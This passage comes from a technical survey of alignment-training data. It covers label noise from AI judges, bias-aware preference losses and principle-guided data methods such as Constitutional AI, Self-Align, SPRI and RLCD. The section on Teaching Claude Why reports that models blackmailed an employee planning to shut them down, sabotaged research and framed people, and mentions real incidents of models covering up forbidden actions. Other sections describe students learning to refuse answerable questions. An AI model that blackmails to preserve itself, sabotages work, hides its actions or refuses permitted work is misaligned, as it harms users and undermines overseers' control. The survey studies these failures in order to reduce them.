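To test whether the 12 verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the key does, and changed only those 12. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Each version was run three times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. On ordinary test questions, the two groups of students abstained 8% and 6% of the time, so the overall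 abstention rate did not reveal the loss.

At a stricter setting, based on another judge's verdicts, rejecting four of the 12 raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the refusal rate was still 54% in one run with none of the 12 rejected.

The students learned to refuse questions about former states and answer those about present-day states, although the judge that trained them had often rejected correct answers about both. The judge, based on OLMo 2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The students refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

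A jury of five judges did not help, although it told right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. At the strict setting it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. Its Qwen students refused 85% of the questions about former-state capitals, and its Llama students refused 95%. The judges come from different developers but tend to reject the same correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding, that nine leading judges provide only about as much independent evidence as two.

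Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary wrong answers accepted | 1% |
| Wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
| Right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 67% |
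| Right answers rejected on certain visible kinds of question | 77–87% |

If preference labels behave in the same way, errors caused by response position in randomly ordered pairs should act like arbitrary errors and mostly affect only the pairs they occur in, while a judge's bias toward longer responses should spread to other pairs. Yue and Vance did not test preference pairs or open-ended writing. Their students had 7–8 billion parameters and trained under a penalty that kept them close to the starting model. The effect also appeared in a second category, questions about which country a place is in. Llama students of strict judges refused 83% of the questions in this category that they had reliably answered, compared with 42% for students of equally strict graders that rejected at random. But the difference in this category disappeared at the lenient setting.

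They also trained students without the judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the student before training, then rewarded it for giving an answer that at least 20 samples agreed on, and for abstaining when no answer reached 20. On average this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and students refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The threshold of 20 was too low for one overconfident student, so choosing a threshold still requires some labelled questions.

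### Training that allows for errors

Several methods adjust the loss instead of the labels. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss at margin m, and ℓ(−m) for the loss with the label reversed. If a share e of the labels has flipped at random, the flip-corrected loss, as Kong and colleagues give it, is

[ (1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

This works because the loss, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the loss on clean data. A correct label occurs with probability 1 − e and gives the expression above, while a flipped label occurs with probability e and gives the same expression with m and −m exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(m) is [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e), which equals 1. For example, with e = 0.2 and a true margin of 2, a correct label gives −0.54 and a flipped one 2.79, and their weighted average is 0.13, the same as the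 loss without noise.

The correction has a price, because the weights grow with the flip rate. At e = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, so individual pairs pull hard in opposite directions and training becomes less stable. A milder alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting them:

(1 − e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m)

This loss is smallest when σ(m) = 1 − e, so at e = 0.2 training stops widening the margin m at about 1.39. It limits overconfidence but does not recover the clean loss.

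Both formulas need an estimate of e. Kong and colleagues instead repair the labels, using about 50 pairs known to be correct. They train a copy of the model on those pairs and look for records where it gives the labeled winner a much lower probability than the loser. They use the clearest cases to train the copy further, then reverse the labels that still look wrong. This beat both adjusted losses at flip rates from 10% to 40%, though only for flips they injected at random.

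PLC-DPO, the method by Cho and colleagues that treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied, needs no clean pairs. It judges each label by the student's own margin. A margin well above the running average counts as evidence for the label, one well below it as evidence of a flip, and one near it as evidence of a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that sum to one and mixes three losses accordingly:

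w_clean ℓ(m) + w_flip ℓ(−m) + w_tie log(1 + exp|m|)

The third term is smallest at m = 0, so it discourages any preference between tied responses. Training begins with ordinary DPO because early margins contain little information. The corrections apply mainly where one weight dominates.

With 30% of labels flipped, judges preferred the PLC-DPO student to one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped data in 61.9% of comparisons. The next-best method scored 56.9%, and four others scored 27–39%. The test used one small model and only 80 prompts, so the top two results are too close to tell apart. PLC-DPO will also treat biased labels as clean if the student already shares their bias, because the student's margins will then support those labels.

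Both formulas for DPO also assume one flip rate for all pairs, although close pairs attract more errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate rates for every example, using clean labels for 5% of the data. Their method works on single responses labelled good or bad. For each example x, an estimator predicts μ(x), the chance that a good response received a bad label, and ν(x), the chance of the reverse. They adjust the estimator until the corrected noisy labels resemble the clean labels on similar text. For a response with the label "good", the loss becomes

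[ (1 − ν) ℓ₁ − μ ℓ₀ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the response is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. When μ and ν both equal e, this is the flip-corrected formula, and the denominator is J for that example. The table shows how much of the variance in clean test labels the reward model explained.

| Dataset | No correction | One rate for all examples | A rate for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
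| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average. The correction also helped the student model, Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model raised its score on a safety test to 0.79, compared with 0.67 with the uncorrected one. However, Pan and colleagues simulated the noise by flipping labels according to another reward model's predictions, so their results don't show how well the estimator would find a real judge's biases.

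Gupta and Joshi found that most methods in this literature have been tested on only one kind of error. In one study, a corrected training signal failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true noise rates. None of the formula-based corrections Gupta and Joshi reviewed has been tested against a loophole that the student can exploit.

### A bias that all annotators share

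Disagreement between annotators gives some information about their biases. If one judge picks list-formatted responses far more often than another on the same pairs, at least one of them is biased. But *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that disagreement cannot reveal a bias that all the annotators share.

They give each annotator k a number θ_k for how much that annotator favours some attribute, such as a list. The chance that annotator k prefers y₁ to y₂ is

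σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θ_k (δ₁ − δ₂) )

where r is the true quality and δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 without it. Now add a constant c to the quality of every response with the attribute, and subtract c from every θ_k. The two changes cancel, and every probability stays the same. The labels therefore fix the differences between annotators, provided that enough of them judge the same pairs, but not their average bias.

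Suppose three judges favour lists by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 in log-odds. Lists may add nothing, in which case these figures are the judges' biases, or lists may be worth 1.0, in which case the biases are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. More verdicts from the same three judges can't distinguish these explanations, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as labels from people known to be unbiased, or has to choose an explanation without it.

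DPO in effect treats the whole preference as quality, as in the second account, and can also amplify that preference. Adding c to the reward for an attribute multiplies the student's odds of producing it by exp(c/β), so at β = 0.1 a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated this by adding signatures to the end of UltraFeedback responses and simulating 60 annotators who favoured women's names by about 1.0 on average. Such annotators would pick the woman's name in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The model signed with women's names half the time before DPO and 96% of the time afterwards.

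Their own method, BA-DPO, adds the term θ_k(δ_w − δ_l) to the DPO margin, where w and l mark the winning and losing responses, and learns θ_k during training. If the bias already explains why a response won, the pair has less effect on the student. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift across two planted attributes and two models. A method that gives more weight to groups of annotators the model fits poorly removed only 4–18%, because a bias common to every group produces little disagreement between them.

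The real annotators favoured longer responses. Training on their labels with DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. The correct length isn't known, so it is unclear how much of the increase should have been removed. Another method, which penalises length directly, removed 77% of it but overcorrected, leaving a student that preferred shorter responses.

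By default, BA-DPO returns the student to the starting model's rate for the attribute, including any bias that model already had. A developer can choose a different target, but has to name the attribute in advance in either case. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of the two attributes in the signatures, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in the student.

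## How do written principles improve a teacher's responses?

A written principle is extra text in the teacher's prompt. It shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow without changing the teacher's weights.

A rule can change how much the responses vary, what they are like on average, or both. Suppose a developer wants explanations of about 80 words, and the teacher writes 120 on average with a standard deviation of 40. The average squared distance from the target splits into two parts:

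average squared error = (mean − target)² + variance

Without a rule, the error is 40² + 40² = 3,200. A rule that fixes the structure of the response might cut the standard deviation to 10 but leave the mean at 120, which gives 1,700. A rule for brevity might lower the mean to 85 but leave the standard deviation at 40, which gives 1,625. With both rules, the error falls to 125.

The structure rule alone makes the teacher's responses more consistent, but nearly all of them are still too long. The rule removes random error but not systematic error, so low variation doesn't prove that the data is good.

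Some variation is also worth keeping. Variation between prompts in subject, style and difficulty prepares the student for new questions, and a rule that makes every response open in the same way reduces it. But if ten samples for one prompt disagree about why the sea is salty, most of that variation is noise.

### Revising a finished response

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied written principles after the teacher had answered. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. An earlier assistant trained on such labels had become evasive because the annotators had rewarded evasive answers. They started with a teacher trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so the teacher tended to help with harmful requests too.

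In one example, a user asks the teacher for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The teacher agrees and recommends VeryEasyHack, an app it has made up. The developer's script then adds a request to identify ways in which this response is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The teacher writes in its critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The script then adds a second request, to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the rewrite, the teacher strongly advises against the hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy, and warns of legal trouble.

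The script stores the original question with the revised answer and leaves out the first answer, the critique and both requests. The student therefore learns to give the revised answer straight away, without seeing the principle behind it.

The stored pair has the same form as the original, so the script can repeat the procedure. Bai and colleagues did so four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. They also had to show the teacher worked examples, because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. Four revisions per prompt produced about 731,000 responses. To keep the student helpful, they added two unrevised responses for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

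A reward model trained on human judgments of harm gave responses higher scores on average after each round of revision, although Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read the samples, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious.

There is much less evidence about how principles affect the variety of responses. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set of principles to produce more varied responses, which would help later training, but they did not measure this. They found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness score.

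In this study, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were still generally less harmful than the originals. Large models revised about as well without a critique, while small models did better with one. The revision request restates the principle, so the principle itself probably accounts for most of the improvement.

As the revised responses scored higher for harmlessness, they scored lower for helpfulness. The resulting student was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was less helpful than either. The larger gains came from a later stage, in which a model used principles to label preference pairs.

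### Giving the rules before the answer

A teacher can also receive the rules before it writes anything. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to LLaMA-65B, a Meta model that had no alignment training. The method, Self-Align, uses the same model as teacher and student, so it needs no existing assistant to copy.

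LLaMA first generates the prompts. Sun and colleagues started from the 175 tasks of *Self-Instruct* and added 20 kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or the law. LLaMA suggests topics for each kind and then writes questions on them.

LLaMA receives 16 principles and five worked examples with each question. The principles cover topics including ethics, candour, step-by-step reasoning and out-of-date knowledge. In one worked example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant first writes a passage of "internal thoughts", noting that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, and picking out the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then explains that it cannot predict the president, offers what it does know and suggests checking a current source. LLaMA follows this pattern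 for each new question, choosing the relevant principles itself.

Sun and colleagues then removed the principles, worked examples and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the questions and answers alone. This removes more than 1,700 tokens of instructions from each prompt. The fine-tuned student also did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA did with the full instructions in its prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute this to generalisation from direct training on good responses. Training on many samples may also average out some of the teacher's random mistakes, so the student mainly learns what the responses have in common.

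The whole procedure required people to write fewer than 300 lines. Sun and colleagues count 77,000 human annotations for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and 52,000 teacher responses for Alpaca, a student of another OpenAI model. Writing a general principle takes more thought than assigning a label, so the saving in effort is smaller than the difference in counts, but still very large.

The principles made the average response more honest and safer, but they also unintentionally led the student to give very short answers and sometimes to recite a passage of Wikipedia without addressing the question. Sun and colleagues corrected this with another round of training, in which they prompted the student to write at length and then trained the base model on the longer responses.

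Orca, a Microsoft project, used instructions to get more information from each response. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) gave the teacher one of 16 system messages, which are general instructions placed before the user's question, with each task. Some were instructions to reason step by step and justify each step, and another was to give an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. The researchers trained a student with 13 billion parameters on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4.

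These system messages fill a gap in ordinary training data, where a response may give only a result, but they set no standard for a correct answer. If the teacher writes "391" for 17 × 23, the student can learn only that number, but "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and the total is 391" also demonstrates a method. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, a student of the same size trained on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. Orca was trained on far more data, some of it from a stronger teacher, so the comparison does not show how much the system messages contributed.

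### Adding variety on purpose

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used instructions to make a dataset more varied. Their method, AttrPrompt, generates labelled text for training classifiers, such as news articles sorted by subject. A thousand identical requests to ChatGPT for a sports article will produce many similar articles. AttrPrompt gives each request a different combination of attributes, such as subtopic, length, style and location. With ten subtopics, three lengths, four styles and five locations, each subject has 600 distinct prompts.

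Each prompt allows a narrower range of responses than the plain request, but the dataset as a whole covers a wider range. The method can also correct a systematic error. Articles written from plain prompts heavily over-represented North America, but when the script draws the region from a list, the developer sets the proportions. With this method, Yu and colleagues matched the performance of plain prompts at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT.

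AttrPrompt controls only the attributes on its list. If the list omits the athletes' sex, for instance, the articles will keep any imbalance the teacher has.

### Writing principles for each prompt

Fixed principles have to be general enough for every prompt, which makes them vague. A rule against harm, for example, gives the teacher little help in responding to someone who has just lost a job, because whether a response is harmful often depends on the situation. *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) therefore had the teacher write new principles for each prompt.

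The teacher drafts principles for each prompt. A critic model comments on them and scores them from 1 to 5, and the teacher rewrites them until they score at least 4 or the process has run four times. The teacher then answers the prompt using the finished principles, and the critic checks the answer against them in a similar loop. The critic does not have to be stronger than the teacher. Each response takes at least four model calls, instead of one for a plain response.

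Zhan and colleagues tested written principles on a task where expert advice was known to help. The model had to respond to one of 30 Reddit posts by people in distress and help the writer see the situation differently, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. Four models answered under different instructions, and GPT-4 scored how well the responses followed principles psychologists had written for the task.

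Putting the psychologists' fixed principles in the prompt raised scores by an average of 11.3% over a plain request. SPRI's principles raised them by 6.1%, and raised empathy scores by 8.4%. Another method prompted the model six times to improve its response, without specifying how. Scores with the psychologists' principles were 16.3% higher than with this method, so its scores must have been about 4% lower than those for the plain request. Repeated revision evidently does not help unless the model has a criterion to revise towards.

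Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as performing comparably to the expert principles, but on this measure its gain was only about half as large. The test favoured the experts because it measured agreement with their own principles. SPRI had some expert help too, though, because its prompt included one of the psychologists' sets of principles as an example. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the test used only 30 posts and one judge model.

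The results suggest that fixed principles are better when experts have written good ones for the task, and that generated principles are a reasonable substitute otherwise. Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on responses produced with SPRI. This substantially improved the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and did not lower their scores on other benchmarks.

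### Which improvements carry over to new situations?

A student can learn the right behaviour on prompts like those in its training data and still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas that had exposed serious misconduct in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one, the model is working through a company's emails when it learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In two similar tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

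Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on cases that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated the scenarios and the responses, and a judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

They then added principles to the teacher's prompt when it wrote responses, and removed the principles before training. The most effective version called for openness about uncertainty, firm opposition to deception, and leaving final decisions to humans. Misconduct fell to about 3%. The judge had again kept only transcripts with the right decision, so the two datasets differed mainly in how the assistant explained itself. It discussed its ethical obligations more often with the principles, and tended to ignore the possibility of misconduct without them. Cutting the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each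 gave similar results, so a difference in size does not explain the gap.

Their best dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no goal of its own to protect and no tools to misuse. To produce it, they divided *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, into short sections. Claude wrote and then improved a difficult request for advice related to a section, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It answered under a general instruction to follow the constitution, then reviewed the whole exchange against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit.

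| Training data | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, written with principles in the prompt | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Requests for advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Requests for advice, without improving the requests | 2% |
| Requests for advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

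The advice data was almost useless without the final rewrite, even though the teacher already had a general instruction to follow the constitution when it answered. The same kind of instruction had worked much better on cases that resembled the tests, so its value seems to depend on the prompts. For the advice data, the teacher had to compare a finished draft with a specific passage. This is similar to the revision step of Constitutional AI, except that the passage is chosen to suit the prompt, while Constitutional AI picks a rule at random.

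The more important difference appeared in a broader automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct, where training on cases like the tests did not improve results and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on test-like cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training data than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

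Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can be more effective than showing the behaviour alone. Their experiments only partly support this. The comparison that best isolates the explanations, 15% against 3%, used tests that were similar to the training data. In the comparison that shows improvement in new situations, the prompts, the length of the data and the way Claude wrote the answers all changed at once. They also tried many datasets, and the best of many results tends to look somewhat better than it is.

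Another of their methods taught the principles more directly, by training a model on generated documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to deal with blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

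In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of intended values before the usual fine-tuning on responses. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. This result helps to explain why documents matter. A set of good responses fits more than one principle, so a student that never sees the intended one may infer the wrong one.

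Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently do not prevent all such failures.

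The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some data improved behaviour in new situations, but training on cases like the tests, their most obvious approach, did not. Lindsey gives a general judgment and does not report a new test of the advice data. Together, the accounts suggest that principles can produce improvements that carry over, but usually do not. Developers have to check for this with tests that differ from the training data, and they may still miss a situation that matters.

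### Where principles fail as instructions

A teacher given a rule can still apply it to the wrong prompts. Suppose 2% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a rule against helping with harm makes the teacher refuse 99% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The dataset then has 198 justified refusals and 490 mistaken ones, so 71% of its refusals are wrong. If the mistakes are concentrated on one kind of question, such as those about medicines, the student may learn to refuse that kind altogether. This happened with former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments, although those errors came from a judge. Constitutional AI limits the danger by applying its rules only to prompts written to provoke harm and using unrevised responses for the rest.

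Rules can also conflict. In the example about the president in 2025, the rule on helpfulness favours giving a name, while the rule on dated knowledge favours declining. Sun and colleagues resolved this conflict by writing an answer that does some of each. A short list of principles does not resolve every conflict this way, so the teacher may handle the same one differently from one sample to the next. In that case the principles add random error instead of removing it. Ranking the rules or adding more worked examples would make the teacher more consistent, but if the developer has chosen the wrong priority, every response will reflect it.

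Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations a day, and says the company tries to develop good judgment in Claude instead. Even when a list includes the right principle, it may not be applied to the prompt that needs it. When Constitutional AI draws four times from 16 principles, the chance that it uses a particular one is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 23%. This does little harm when principles overlap, as many in Constitutional AI did, but if only one mentions a certain danger, about three-quarters of the prompts are never checked for it.

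Self-Align avoids this by showing the teacher all its rules every time, which limits the list to what fits in the prompt. This was a serious constraint for 2023 models but is much less of one for current models, which accept far longer prompts. With SPRI, the teacher can write a rule for a case that nobody foresaw, but only if it can identify the relevant issue. For example, a teacher that cannot identify an interaction between two medicines will not write a principle about it.

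Errors are hardest to notice when all the examples share them. The worked example in Self-Align gives the assistant's knowledge cutoff as September 2021. A teacher that copies this will repeat the date in every answer about the cutoff, whether or not it is correct for the model being trained. The answers will be consistent and follow the rule on candour, so neither repeated sampling nor a check against the principles will reveal a mistake.

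Some shared errors come from the teacher's habits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the current date and a willingness to blackmail in a fictional scenario. By comparing Gemini's training with that of Olmo, an open model, they traced both traits largely to the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning responses. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's responses removed the traits, but leaving the prompts out of the training data did not. A developer can write a rule against a known habit, but removing one that nobody has noticed may require a different teacher.

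## Do written principles make preference labels more reliable?

Developers can use written principles at two points when producing preference data. They can give the principles to the judge as the standard for comparing two finished responses. Or they can prompt the teacher for good behaviour in one response and its opposite in the other, which fixes the ranking before the responses are written.

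### Giving the judge a principle

The second stage of Constitutional AI follows the first approach. Bai and colleagues had the student they trained on revised responses write two responses to each of their prompts designed to provoke harm. The judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two responses marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers turned the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" into soft labels, as in the PaLM 2 study described earlier. They trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the final student less harmful than models trained on human labels alone.

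With a soft label p, the reward model's loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(p/(1 − p)). That gap is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 3.89 for a label of 0.98. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening the gap even on pairs that the judge rated as close. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels, which they attribute to the judge's probabilities being fairly accurate.

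When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers then limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked better than a range of 0.2 to 0.8. For a label near 1, the narrower range has the same effect as the label smoothing described earlier with e = 0.4. The label still shows which response won but loses most of the information about how clear the win was.

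Drawing one principle at random for each label limits the damage from any badly worded principle. If 12 of the 16 principles favour the first response in a certain kind of pair, the reward model learns from many such pairs a preference of about 75% for that response. Bai and colleagues found the resulting scores more robust than those from a single principle, but they did not quantify the difference.

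Drawing principles at random cannot correct a fault that most of them share. Student models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Written principles also help little if the judge cannot apply them. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with the same 16 principles, using Meta's early LLaMA models as judges. The reward model trained on the 7-billion-parameter judge's labels agreed with people on only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs, which is worse than chance. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, agreement was 45.7%, and adding worked examples to that judge's prompt raised it to 57.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful"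 may pick the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful".

### Building the ranking into the pair

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) labels preference pairs without a judge. Yang and colleagues make two versions of each prompt by inserting a short description just before the assistant's answer, such as "ethical response" in one and "unethical response" in the other. The teacher model answers both, and RLCD automatically labels the answer to the positive prompt as preferred. The two prompts are otherwise as similar as possible, so that the responses differ in little besides the intended quality.

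These labels have no position bias, because no model compares the responses. They are wrong whenever the negative prompt happens to produce the better response. Yang and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which the quality of a response varies around the prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1. A judge sees each response's quality with an added error of the same size. For two samples from one prompt, such a judge is right 75% of the time. If the two prompts differ in average quality by Δ, labelling by prompt is right with probability

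Φ(Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 76% at Δ = 1 and 98% at Δ = 3, so a gap of about one standard deviation is enough to match the judge.

In the same model, the drawback of a wide gap is that it produces few hard pairs, meaning pairs whose responses differ in quality by less than 0.2. With two samples from one prompt, 11% of pairs are hard, and the judge labels 52.8% of them correctly. With Δ = 3, only 1.2% of pairs are hard, and labelling by prompt is correct for 57.4% of them.

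Real labels were much less accurate than 98%. Yang and colleagues checked them against a reward model trained on human preferences. With the smaller LLaMA as teacher, 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels and 68% of its helpfulness labels matched the reward model's preferences, compared with 44% and 56% for labels from a LLaMA judge. With the larger LLaMA, the figures were 60% and 74% for RLCD, and 46% and 66% for the judge.

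The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the RLCD student to a student trained by ordinary RLAIF, and to one trained on RLCD's own pairs after a judge relabelled them. Every student was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The column headings give the size of the model that produced the training data.

| Test | Against RLAIF, 7B | Against RLAIF, 30B | Against relabelled pairs, 7B | Against relabelled pairs, 30B |
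|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 71.0% | 55.3% | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness on ordinary prompts | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The small model was evidently much better at writing contrasting responses than at ranking them afterwards. Most of this advantage disappeared with the larger model. At that size, human raters found RLCD equal to RLAIF or slightly better, so they did not share GPT-4's preference for RLAIF's story outlines. Judges used in 2026 are far stronger than either LLaMA model, so contrasting prompts probably have a smaller advantage in label accuracy now.

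To test whether the positive prompt alone explained the gain, Yang and colleagues also used it to generate both responses in each pair and had the judge pick the winner. RLCD beat this version in 81.2% of harmlessness comparisons and 89.9% of helpfulness comparisons, about the same as against ordinary RLAIF. The gain therefore depends on the contrast between prompts, though for the small model this was not enough by itself, since relabelling the same pairs with a judge removed the benefit.

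Any other difference between the responses to the two prompts also becomes part of the label. In early trials, students quickly learned to open most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many references to politeness from the descriptions. When the descriptions covered only harmlessness, the student often gave harmless answers that had nothing to do with the conversation. On the helpfulness test, RLCD students trained on the small model's data wrote 118 tokens on average, compared with 35 for RLAIF. Some of that length was useful, but it may also have helped RLCD when GPT-4 judged the responses.

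### Why very easy pairs may teach little

A pair contributes little to training once the reward model ranks it confidently. A pair with score gap m gives a training signal of strength 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. A reward model can reach a large gap on contrasting pairs by learning to recognise obviously bad responses. During reinforcement learning, however, it has to rank several attempts by the same student that are usually close in quality.

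In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained reward models on pairs of increasing difficulty. The first quarter of the data consists of contrasting pairs like those in RLCD. The next two quarters pair an ordinary response with a deliberately bad or deliberately good one. In all three quarters, the prompts determine the label. In the last quarter, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compares two ordinary responses.

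GPT-4o checked the assumed rankings in the middle two quarters. It preferred the supposedly worse response in 11–15% of pairs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 4–9% from Llama 3 8B and 1–3% from Qwen2.5 32B. Stronger teachers more reliably follow the instruction to write a better or worse response, so their labels contain fewer errors.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained Llama 3 8B to the same model before training.

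| Pairs used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, labelled as in Constitutional AI | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| Contrasting pairs only (RLCD) | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Ordinary pairs, judged with reasoning in both orders | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| All four quarters, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| All four quarters, in random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
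| All four quarters, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of pairs and differ only in how the judge labelled them, so better labelling alone improved results by 3 to 6 percentage points. With better labelling, ordinary pairs also outperformed contrasting ones, which supports the view that clean but easy pairs are not enough.

Mixing the difficulties helped only when the quarters were in the right order. When they were in random order, the student did no better than one trained on well-labelled ordinary pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward model should learn clear distinctions before subtle ones. But the order also determines which pairs the model trains on last. In the best version these are ordinary pairs, which most resemble what the reward model will score during reinforcement learning, and this may explain part of the gain.

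### From principles to rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a response. For the question about the salty sea, the criteria might be that the response names the source of the salt, avoids false causes and suits a ten-year-old. A judge scores the response, either on each criterion or once for the whole list, and the student trains on the score as its reward. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check.

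Position can still bias a judge that scores one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour score options at particular positions in the rubric. Averaging scores over a few random orders of the options reduced this bias for most models, but it improved agreement with people mainly for the most biased judges.

A list of criteria also leaves much of the decision open. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models extract principles from three sets of preference data and then applied each list in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and chose a winner. In the other, a model voted under each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods produced the same winner in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both are reasonable ways to apply a list that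 doesn't, for example, rank correctness against brevity. Dropping weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement to 78%.

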